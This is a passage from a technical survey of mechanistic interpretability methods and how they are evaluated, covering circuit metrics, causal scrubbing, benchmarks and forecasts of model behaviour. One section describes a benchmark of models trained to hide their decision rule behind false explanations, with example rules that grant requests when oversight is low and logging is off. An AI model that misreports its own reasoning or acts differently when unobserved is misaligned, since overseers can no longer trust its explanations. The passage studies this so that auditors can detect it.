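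The researchers then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They gave both models a double-quoted string and calculated the change to the sparse coordinate for quote type that would make the string look single-quoted. They translated this change through the bridge, and it steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In a second task, a line should end in a colon if it begins with `while` but not if it begins with `return`. The same kind of edit made the colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

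These are two hand-picked coordinates in four-layer models, and the paper calls the results preliminary. They show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that represents the type of mark, but not that the dense model computes or uses this variable through the same nine edges, since two networks can compute the same variable in different ways. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals.

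### A small model as a test bed

A sparse model can also provide known answers for testing other methods. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer model for this purpose, trained on simple children's stories. Its weights are dense, but each feed-forward layer keeps only the 8 most active of its 8,192 neurons on each token. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the structure that dictionary methods assume.

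The sparse network's neurons are much easier to describe than those of a dense network. In a detection test like the one for dictionary entries, where guessing is right 50% of the time, judgements based on automatically written descriptions were right 87% of the time. The figure was 61% for a dense model with equal prediction loss and 67% for a dense model of equal width, so the gain comes mainly from sparsity, not width. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer could reproduce at least 95% of the probability of the model's answer, with a median of 12. These circuits were not always complete. In one, 3 neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the answer's probability, so other neurons must also support it.

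Korznikov and colleagues knew the true vectors, so they could check how well dictionaries recover them. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, each with the right number of entries. The average cosine between a true output vector and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity rules, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from having the same form as the layer it imitates. These results support using transcoders in attribution graphs, though even the transcoders recovered the vectors only roughly.

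The researchers also compressed the layer into a dense one with 1,024 neurons. On average, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a dense neuron responded to, and in one example, the main ones were unrelated. Superposition predicts this, but it conflicts with Cammarata's view that patterns share a neuron because they are similar. However, the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse one, so the result may not apply to neurons that develop in ordinary training.

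### Outputs that split into named concepts

Another way to build in an explanation is to fix the variables' meanings before training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of strictly one after another. The researchers used language models to compile a list of more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones, and to label the training text with them.

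A "concept module" sits between the last layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The first part is a sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by its concept's strength. The second is a similar sum over a much larger set of unnamed concepts. The residual is whatever remains. Since the last matrix is linear, each logit splits in the same way. If a token's logit is 6, the split might be 2.5 from "contract law", 1 from other named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. Setting "contract law" to zero while holding the rest fixed would lower the logit to exactly 3.5.

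Adding the module reduces performance much less than making the weights sparse does. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. In experiments over a thousandfold range of compute, the reduction stayed small and did not grow. Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted the concepts better and relied less on the residual.

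The residual is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, so the three would add up to h even if the concepts were random. The exact sum is therefore not evidence for the labels. The explanation is informative only if the named part is large and its labels are accurate. Madsen and colleagues warn that the residual may carry most of the information, or that a concept labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender. Their training counteracts both problems, for instance by randomly dropping parts of the residual and by sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the true labels.

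Even with perfect labels, the module would not explain the computation before it. It receives h after all the transformer's layers have run, and small networks compute the concept strengths from h. In a causal model, this gives exact edges from the concepts to the output but does not show how the input determines the concepts. For the determinant at the start of this report, such a module might attribute the wrong symbol to a concept like "negative term", without showing how the network counted the columns or why the correction failed. The model can also score how much each input token affected the output, but these scores also leave out the steps in between. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

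## Measuring how much of the computation is explained

Any explanation adds up exactly if we count whatever it misses as a residual or an error. To measure how much it covers, researchers remove the parts it leaves out and test how well the rest of the network still works. The result depends heavily on how they remove those parts and what they measure.

### Three requirements for a circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and they set three requirements for it. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model when everything else is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

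Faithfulness is usually measured as the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit preserves, as in the formula Arora and colleagues used for circuits of neurons.

Completeness needs a different test. Suppose heads A and B can each produce a lead of 3 logits, and the lead is still 3 when both are active. A circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3, which shows that the circuit is missing B. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the circuit with the model after removing the same heads from each. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so this test can cover only some of them. In an attribution graph, the closest measure of completeness is the share of influence that comes from features instead of error nodes.

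The same two heads make minimality hard to test. If a circuit contains both, removing only one changes nothing, so each would look unnecessary in a naive test. Wang and colleagues kept a head if removing it made a difference once some other set of heads was gone. B stays under this rule because removing it makes a difference once A is gone.

A circuit's size also depends on the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time, with EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of all connections from gradients. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to reach a faithful circuit. The size of a published circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

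### What replaces the removed parts

Ablating a component requires choosing a value to replace its output. Suppose a head's output is always 5 plus or minus 1, where the 5 makes names likely in general and the sign selects one of two names. Zero ablation removes both contributions. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 5, so it removes only the choice between the names. Resample ablation uses the output from another prompt, which also keeps the 5 but may select the wrong name.

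Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the right ablation depends on the question. Zero ablation suits explaining why the model writes a name at all, and mean ablation suits explaining which name it writes. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys them, and the program fails. So even when researchers know the program, they can't say which circuit is correct until they have chosen an ablation.

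For the circuit that completes "Mary", Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, and got results above 100% and below 0%. The result also depends on the order of averaging. If the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the circuit recovers 4/4.5, or 89%, of the average lead. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138% instead. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

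An average can also hide how the circuit behaves when the model is wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same 26 heads separately on prompts where GPT-2 small chose the right name and prompts where it chose the wrong one:

| What replaces the other heads' outputs | Faithfulness | Correct choices reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
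| Values from another prompt | 0.644 | about 91% | 40.6% |
| Constants learned to disturb the model least | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With only two names to choose from, choosing at random would reproduce half of GPT-2's errors. The circuit does worse because it tends to give the right answer even when GPT-2 doesn't. With mean ablation, three automated methods reproduced at most 41.7% of the errors, although their objective was to match the model's probabilities rather than the correct answers.

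Circuits may reproduce errors less well partly because errors are often close decisions, which a small discrepancy can reverse. On one set of science questions, a circuit in Llama 3.1 reproduced 80.0% of the correct answers, but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors, and 54.9% of the errors themselves. On the names task, however, the circuit still reproduced errors less often than equally close correct answers. Zhang and colleagues then searched for further heads, at particular token positions, that would recover the errors. Adding 63 of these raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. GPT-2 had made just 225 errors on those 26,000 prompts, so a circuit can miss nearly all of them and still get an excellent average, the same problem as with the textbook rule for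 the determinant.

### When other components take over

If removing a head changes little, the model may not need it, or other heads may have compensated for its absence. GPT-2's names circuit has backup heads that copy the right name when the main heads are removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks the bottle, but if it hadn't been thrown, the second would have broken it.

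Suppose the main head produces a lead of 3 and the backup contributes nothing. If we remove the main head, the backup starts contributing 2.5, so the lead falls by only 0.5. Removing the backup alone changes nothing. Removing both reduces the lead by 3, although the separate effects add up to only 0.5. To measure the main head's true effect, we have to remove it while holding the backup at its original value.

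Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this without knowing in advance which components are backups. They repeat the ablation many times, holding different sets of later components at their original values, and average the results. In GPT-2, the main heads' measured effect rose from 0.14 with the ordinary method to 1.16 with the new one, and the backups' effect fell from 0.74 to 0.60. But when the researchers held all the later candidates fixed while searching for circuits, the circuits got worse in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 one score improved and two fell.

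Because of compensation, the model may be able to do largely without a faithful circuit, as with the three neurons for "mirror" in the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also report the share of the lead that disappears when the circuit itself is removed. They subtract the average damage to other tasks from this score, because heads that every task needs would otherwise score well. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by one gradient-based method disabled the target task about as effectively as removing those chosen by the best methods. On three of the five, though, it damaged the other tasks more than the target.

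### Loss recovered

Circuit scores concern one task. When a dictionary or transcoder replaces part of a network, researchers usually measure the effect on ordinary text through the prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability:

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the substitute) / (loss with the part removed − loss of the full model)

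If removing a layer gives a loss of 10.0, the full model has 3.0 and the substitute 3.2, the score is 6.8/7.0, or 97%.

The score is high mainly because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 10.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 22,000, which is close to guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. If removing the layer had raised the loss only to 3.5, the same substitute would have scored 0.3/0.5, or 60%. This makes percentages hard to compare across layers or models.

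The remaining 0.2 also matters more than it seems to, because the last improvements in loss take most of the training compute. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers converted loss into compute by estimating how much training would produce a model with the same loss. When they replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, as mentioned earlier.

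In newer figures from the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the two measures differ widely. Keeping only the important parts raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. Against a baseline of 10.0, that would count as 96–97% of the loss recovered, but it matches the loss of a model trained with only 8–12% of the compute. The compute figure doesn't show which abilities were lost, and a model trained for less time may fail in different places from one containing an imperfect substitute.

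### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary ablation tests a claim about which parts of the network matter. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests a claim about what those parts represent. The experimenter simultaneously makes every change that should not affect the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

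Take the network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it stores X + Y and then adds Z. To scrub this hypothesis on the input (1, 2, 3):

1. Replace the activations said to hold X + Y with those from another input that has the same sum, such as (2, 1, 8).
2. Replace the activations said to carry Z with those from another input where Z is 3, such as (7, 5, 3).
3. Replace all activations that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with those from randomly chosen inputs.
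4. Let the network finish. The output should still be 6.

If the first place really held only X, it would now supply 2 instead of 1, Y would come from a random input, and the output would usually be wrong. For a longer hypothesis, the experimenter does this at every step, working backwards from the output. The score is the share of performance that remains, and one can calculate it the same way as loss recovered.

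The same activation may matter on one route through the network and not on another, so the full procedure treats every route separately. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through or around each of 24 attention and feed-forward layers, which gives about 17 million routes before counting heads or tokens. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, so the full procedure is often infeasible.

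Passing this test doesn't prove that a hypothesis is correct either. A hypothesis that marks nothing as irrelevant passes automatically, so longer hypotheses have to be penalised. Random replacements can also miss rare combinations that would break the behaviour, so Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversarial search for them.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

These tests use a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the model reaches a certain accuracy.

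Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 99 and should output the largest. We could prove its accuracy by running all 100 million inputs, which takes no understanding of the model. But if our explanation is that the model attends to the largest number and copies it, we can try a shorter proof. We check that attention rises enough from each number to the next, which takes 99 comparisons, and that copying each of the 100 numbers makes it the model's top output. If the explanation is wrong, these checks fail and the proof guarantees only a low accuracy. So a short proof of high accuracy is evidence that the explanation is right, and we can measure both the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees.

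Short proofs of a model's accuracy are difficult because they have to bound the effect of the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.05 logits. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically around 0.5. But a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which every term lowers the lead and the total is 5. If the right answer leads by 4, the proof fails even though the model is correct. Checking the terms individually might make the proof succeed, but it also makes it longer. The worst-case allowances also compound from one step of the computation to the next.

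Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for small transformers that find the largest number in a list, and tested them on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Gross and colleagues identified compounding unexplained noise as a key obstacle. This problem would be far worse in a language model, where billions of terms would be left unexplained and correct output has no short definition.

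### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Research groups used to choose their own tasks, ablations and scores, which made it hard to tell which methods were better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed these choices in a public benchmark. It has four main tasks (completing names, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and uses models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. One of its two tracks is for methods that find circuits, and the other is for methods that find the variables of a given causal model.

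In the circuit track, a method ranks the network's connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of them. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

CPR = area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better)
CMD = area between the curve and 1 (lower is better)

CPR and CMD differ when a circuit does the task better than the model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would get a CPR of 1.5, which looks excellent, but a poor CMD of 0.5. CPR suits a search for parts that help with the task, but CMD is the relevant score for an explanation of what the model does.

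EAP-IG was the best baseline on average by both scores. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, while random circuits scored about 0.7. Patching every connection individually gives exact effects, but its CMD on the names task was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss the effects of removing several together.

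Distributed Alignment Search came first in the variable track, but it had the advantage of being the only method that used the causal model to construct its features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations. No baseline convincingly found the carry variable, which comes from this benchmark and is discussed in the section on false matches. The best score at any layer was 65% in Llama, and the results in Gemma 2 were at chance.

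Later entries improved some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the rankings of several methods raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43, but the CMD stayed at 0.03. Another entry filtered out connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to another. It matched or slightly improved on the best CMD for several tasks but did much worse on a multiple-choice task in Llama (a CMD of 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG). Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner.

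One team entered the variable track and added a nonlinear step to Distributed Alignment Search. For facts about cities in Llama, average accuracy across layers rose from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The method did no better than the baseline on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible map might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

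Which method ranks first still depends on the score used. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that trains its ranking by ablating what lies outside the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared that paper's published circuits with their own on twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR and became faithful at smaller sizes, but they overshot so much that their average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for the newer circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues were testing their own method, although they ran it only once and without tuning.

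The benchmark's tasks are short and their answers are easy to score. For the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues kept only combinations of model and task in which the model is right at least 75% of the time. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that such controlled settings reveal little about frontier models, and they are organising a competition on olympiad mathematics instead.

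### What the scores leave out

None of these scores depends on the features' labels. If we switched the names "Texas" and "California" on two groups of features, the circuit's faithfulness, the loss recovered and the length of any proof would stay the same, but the explanation would be false. In the BERT experiment described earlier, the swap score was perfect even though the label was wrong.

Existing tests of feature labels check whether a label predicts when the feature is active, which doesn't settle what a reader can infer from that activity. A feature labelled "deception" might be active on stories about liars and news reports about fraud, so its label would pass the test. But someone who sees the feature active during a conversation could be wrong to conclude that the model is deceiving the user.

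An explained model can also have a high average score while failing to reproduce a rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 10,000, and the explained model misses it completely, which raises the loss by 5 on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by 0.0005, which in the example with losses of 10.0 and 3.0 lowers the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An auditor who cares about that behaviour would have to measure the loss on texts where it occurs, and so would need to know what to look for.

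## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation can pass every test in the last section and still not help predict what the model will do on a new input. Using the explanation to forecast the model's behaviour tests this directly, and can also expose wrong labels, which don't affect circuit scores. For example, someone who has switched the labels "Texas" and "California" will forecast the wrong capitals.

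### What a fair test requires

The researcher should record the prediction before running the network on the test input, because it is easy to explain an output after seeing it.

The test inputs should also differ in kind from those used to build the explanation, since rival explanations often agree on familiar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. One explanation is that the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, and another is that it uses gender directly. Both explanations are reproducible, but only testing their different predictions on unfamiliar data can show which one to act on. For instance, a sentence about a male nurse might distinguish them.

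Finally, the forecast should beat methods that don't use an explanation of the network. One is the network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. Another is a linear probe trained to predict from the activations whether the answer will be right. A third is a second language model that reads some of the network's past inputs and outputs and guesses the next output. This last baseline can be strong when outputs are repetitive, as in the integration problems, where Qwen produced a minus sign every time.

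None of the studies below meets all these conditions. Several report an AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

### Forecasting mistakes with a causal model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be correct. They used Distributed Alignment Search to locate the variables of causal models that earlier researchers had proposed and checked. They assumed that the network answers familiar prompts correctly by computing these variables, so if it fails to compute them on a new prompt, its answer is probably wrong.

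Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether a variable from the new prompt still works when moved into familiar ones. In the task where the network has to complete a sentence with the right name, the variable records whether that name came first or second in the prompt. Suppose the new prompt is in Spanish and the network answers with the first name. The method then works like this:

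1. Save the activations that should hold "first" in the run on the Spanish prompt.
2. Copy them into the runs on, say, ten familiar prompts that the network answers correctly.
3. Use the causal model to work out the new answers. Each run should now produce the first name in its own prompt.
4. Count the matches. If nine of the ten runs produce the expected name, the score is 0.9 and the Spanish answer is probably right. If only four do, it is probably wrong.

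The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read "first" or "second" from the same activations. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. A score of 0.98 suggests that the network has clearly computed the variable, while 0.55 suggests that the activation lies near the boundary between the two values. Value probing takes about half as much compute as generating an answer, while counterfactual simulation with ten familiar prompts takes about ten times as much.

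Neither method requires examples of wrong answers, which helps when mistakes are rare. But counterfactual simulation usually requires the network's answer to the new prompt, so it estimates whether an existing answer is right rather than forecasting what the network will write. This is still useful to someone who can't check the answer independently.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on the names task, the price comparison from the Alpaca study, facts about entities (from a benchmark called RAVEL), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP. They changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the right answer, and chose changes that noticeably lowered the network's accuracy. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the AUROCs for six of the ten changes:

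| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence (best version) | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names | Different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts | Different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions | Added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
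| UnlearnHP | Rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The simpler methods were more competitive on familiar prompts. The probe scored 0.955 on prices, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, and confidence did slightly better on the exam questions.

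Part of the improvement could come from the procedure rather than the choice of variables. The study allows a cleaner comparison because it trained the same kind of probe at different places in the network. Averaged over the ten changes, this probe scored 0.78 on the variables found by causal tests, 0.71 on the last token of the prompt, and 0.68 on activations outside the causal model. So locating the variables seems to help by itself, though by less than the best rows in the table suggest.

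Locations in the network with higher swap accuracy generally gave better forecasts, but the relation disappeared as swap accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers passed the swap test but were of little use for predicting mistakes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is correct. A causal model that leaves out the step where mistakes happen will not forecast them well.

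The method also needs a causal model to start from. The exam questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers knew only the multiple-choice format that the questions share. The improvement on these questions was small. The researchers did not test a second language model that reads past outputs.

### Attention patterns that forecast a rule they don't carry out

Counterfactual simulation relies on variables that affect the answer. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a pattern inside a network can help predict the network's behaviour even if the pattern does not affect the answer.

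They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could do this by either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the training data perfectly. They disagree on a string such as

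( ) ) (

which has two of each, but after the third symbol there have been two closing parentheses and only one opening one. The counting rule accepts this string and the nesting rule rejects it.

All the networks were at least 99% accurate on the familiar kind of string, but their behaviour on the new kind varied widely. Some followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Eighteen one-layer networks used only the first symbol, a shortcut that would have failed on the training data. The researchers suspect this shortcut was left over from early in training, and the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

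To forecast which rule a network would follow on new strings, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of familiar strings. In some heads, the amount of attention separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. If a network had a head that did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, they forecast that the network would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. The forecast missed about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule, probably because a network can follow it without such a head.

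The researchers then scored the forecasts on networks they had set aside, using a baseline that knew only each network's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small):

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC on randomly chosen networks | AUROC on networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
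| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, knowing how a network had been built was more useful for predicting its behaviour than examining its internals. For unfamiliar combinations, only the internals helped. But general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted behaviour as well as the attention heads did, and using them required no knowledge of nesting. The experiment therefore shows that internals can be used to predict behaviour, but not that a human interpretation of them makes the predictions more accurate.

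Next, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols and measured the effect on new strings. Networks with heads that always attended more to positions that break the nesting rule followed the rule less after the change, as expected if those heads helped to carry it out. A more common kind of head switched between attending more to positions that break the rule and attending more to those that don't, depending on how the string ended. Networks with this kind of head followed the rule more after the change, so the head's attention pattern had worked against the rule even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it.

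Such a correlation can arise if the training that produces the rule also produces the head as a side effect. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers. Red hair can help predict how someone will respond to a drug, but dyeing it won't change the response. Similarly, strengthening the switching heads to make a network follow the nesting rule would probably have the opposite effect. Forecasting can sometimes work without the causal explanation that control requires.

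The study also found that an ablation's effect depends on the inputs. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may therefore be important on others.

In a second experiment, 79 larger networks turned English statements into questions. Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as "does", predicted which networks would move the right verb in unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. However, ablating these heads had almost no effect.

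These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who forecast individual answers from one network. Li and colleagues forecast which rule a network follows, and they could check the correlation on many networks trained for the same task. The developer of a large language model doesn't have many such networks to check it on.

### Models that conceal their decision rule

The simplest way to learn how a language model makes decisions is to ask it, but its answer may be false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much examining a model's internals helps reveal how it makes decisions when its own explanation is missing or misleading.

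Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to make yes/no decisions by its own hidden rule. Every input describes a case in ten fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A model might, for example, grant a request if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly. Others learned to give false explanations based on fields their rule never uses, for example by saying that the user was unauthorised. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

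For each model, GPT-5.1 read ten inputs, the model's decisions on them, and the output of at most one tool, then wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 more inputs. This design fixes the forecasts in advance and includes, as a baseline, a second language model that has only read past outputs. However, the new inputs are of the same kind as the first ten, so the benchmark doesn't test forecasts under changed conditions.

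| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Accuracy: no explanation training | Accuracy: correct explanations | Accuracy: false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP scores for each field | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
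| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. Otherwise the best tool was RelP, the scoring method that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits of neurons. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. (The 90% margins of error are about 2 points either way.)

Another baseline makes RelP's success look more modest. A simple program with no access to the models' internals sampled decision trees that fit the ten examples and combined their votes. It reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, so for models with false explanations it was only 0.2 points behind RelP. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree, but this also means that much of what RelP adds could come from a good assumption about the rule's form.

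RelP helped most when there was little other evidence. With only three past decisions instead of ten, it was about 10 points ahead of the language model without a tool. When the rules used four fields, no method did much better than always guessing the more common answer, which could be right up to 60% of the time. RelP still helped GPT-5.1 name the right fields in these cases, but ten examples were not enough to work out the thresholds.

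Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in the best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision when we already know the past decisions, any explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the model's full rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

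To find out why most tools failed, the researchers measured what their scores for each field depended on. Whether the field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoder and logit-lens methods. (The logit lens applies the network's final matrix to earlier layers.) Several of these methods' scores depended mainly on which field was being scored. The methods had captured how the model represents its input rather than what determines its output. This fits the earlier finding that a feature can have an accurate label without affecting the output.

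An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the forecasts, but it gained only 1–2 points over RelP. The models are small, their rules are artificial, and nobody could choose which inputs to ask about, whereas a real auditor would. Still, Zhong and colleagues find it worrying that most tools add nothing even in this favourable setting.

Another option is to train a model to give correct explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of experiments, such as whether removing a hint from the prompt or patching an activation would change the answer. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. The training labels came from running the experiments, so this method still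 needs many experiments at the start but can reduce the number needed later.

### Forecasting which olympiad solutions will hold up

The mathematics competition organised by Štefánik and colleagues uses much harder tasks and stronger models. Participants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a kind of change to the problem. They must forecast whether the model will also solve the changed versions. For a geometry problem, the organisers might change the side lengths of a triangle and use a short program to calculate the new answer. They call a solution non-robust if the model fails on most of the changed versions.

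The competition uses 150 problems for training and keeps 30 secret for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The organisers have tried two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the uncertainties are 7.5 and 10.1 points respectively, so the probe may be little better than guessing.

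Entries closed on 25 October 2026, and the organisers plan to hold a workshop on 11 December. No results appear to be public yet. A high score would show that a forecast works on difficult problems, but the forecast might not use an explanation, because the rules also allow methods based on confidence or behaviour.

### Outputs too rare to sample

All these tests concern behaviour common enough to observe. A harmful output that occurs once in 100 million inputs would probably not appear in a test of 100,000, but it could appear every day in a widely used product.

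In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model gives a particular token the highest logit. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight formally defined ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero.

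Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the target token gets the highest logit exactly when a certain word occurs, and the word occurs in 1 of 10 million inputs. If we draw inputs that contain the word half the time, each success counts as (1/10,000,000) / (1/2), or 0.0000002. Half the samples succeed, so the average is the correct probability, 1 in 10 million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find the words that raise the target token's logit. One method treats each position in the input separately, while the other changes one word at a time and can find combinations of words.

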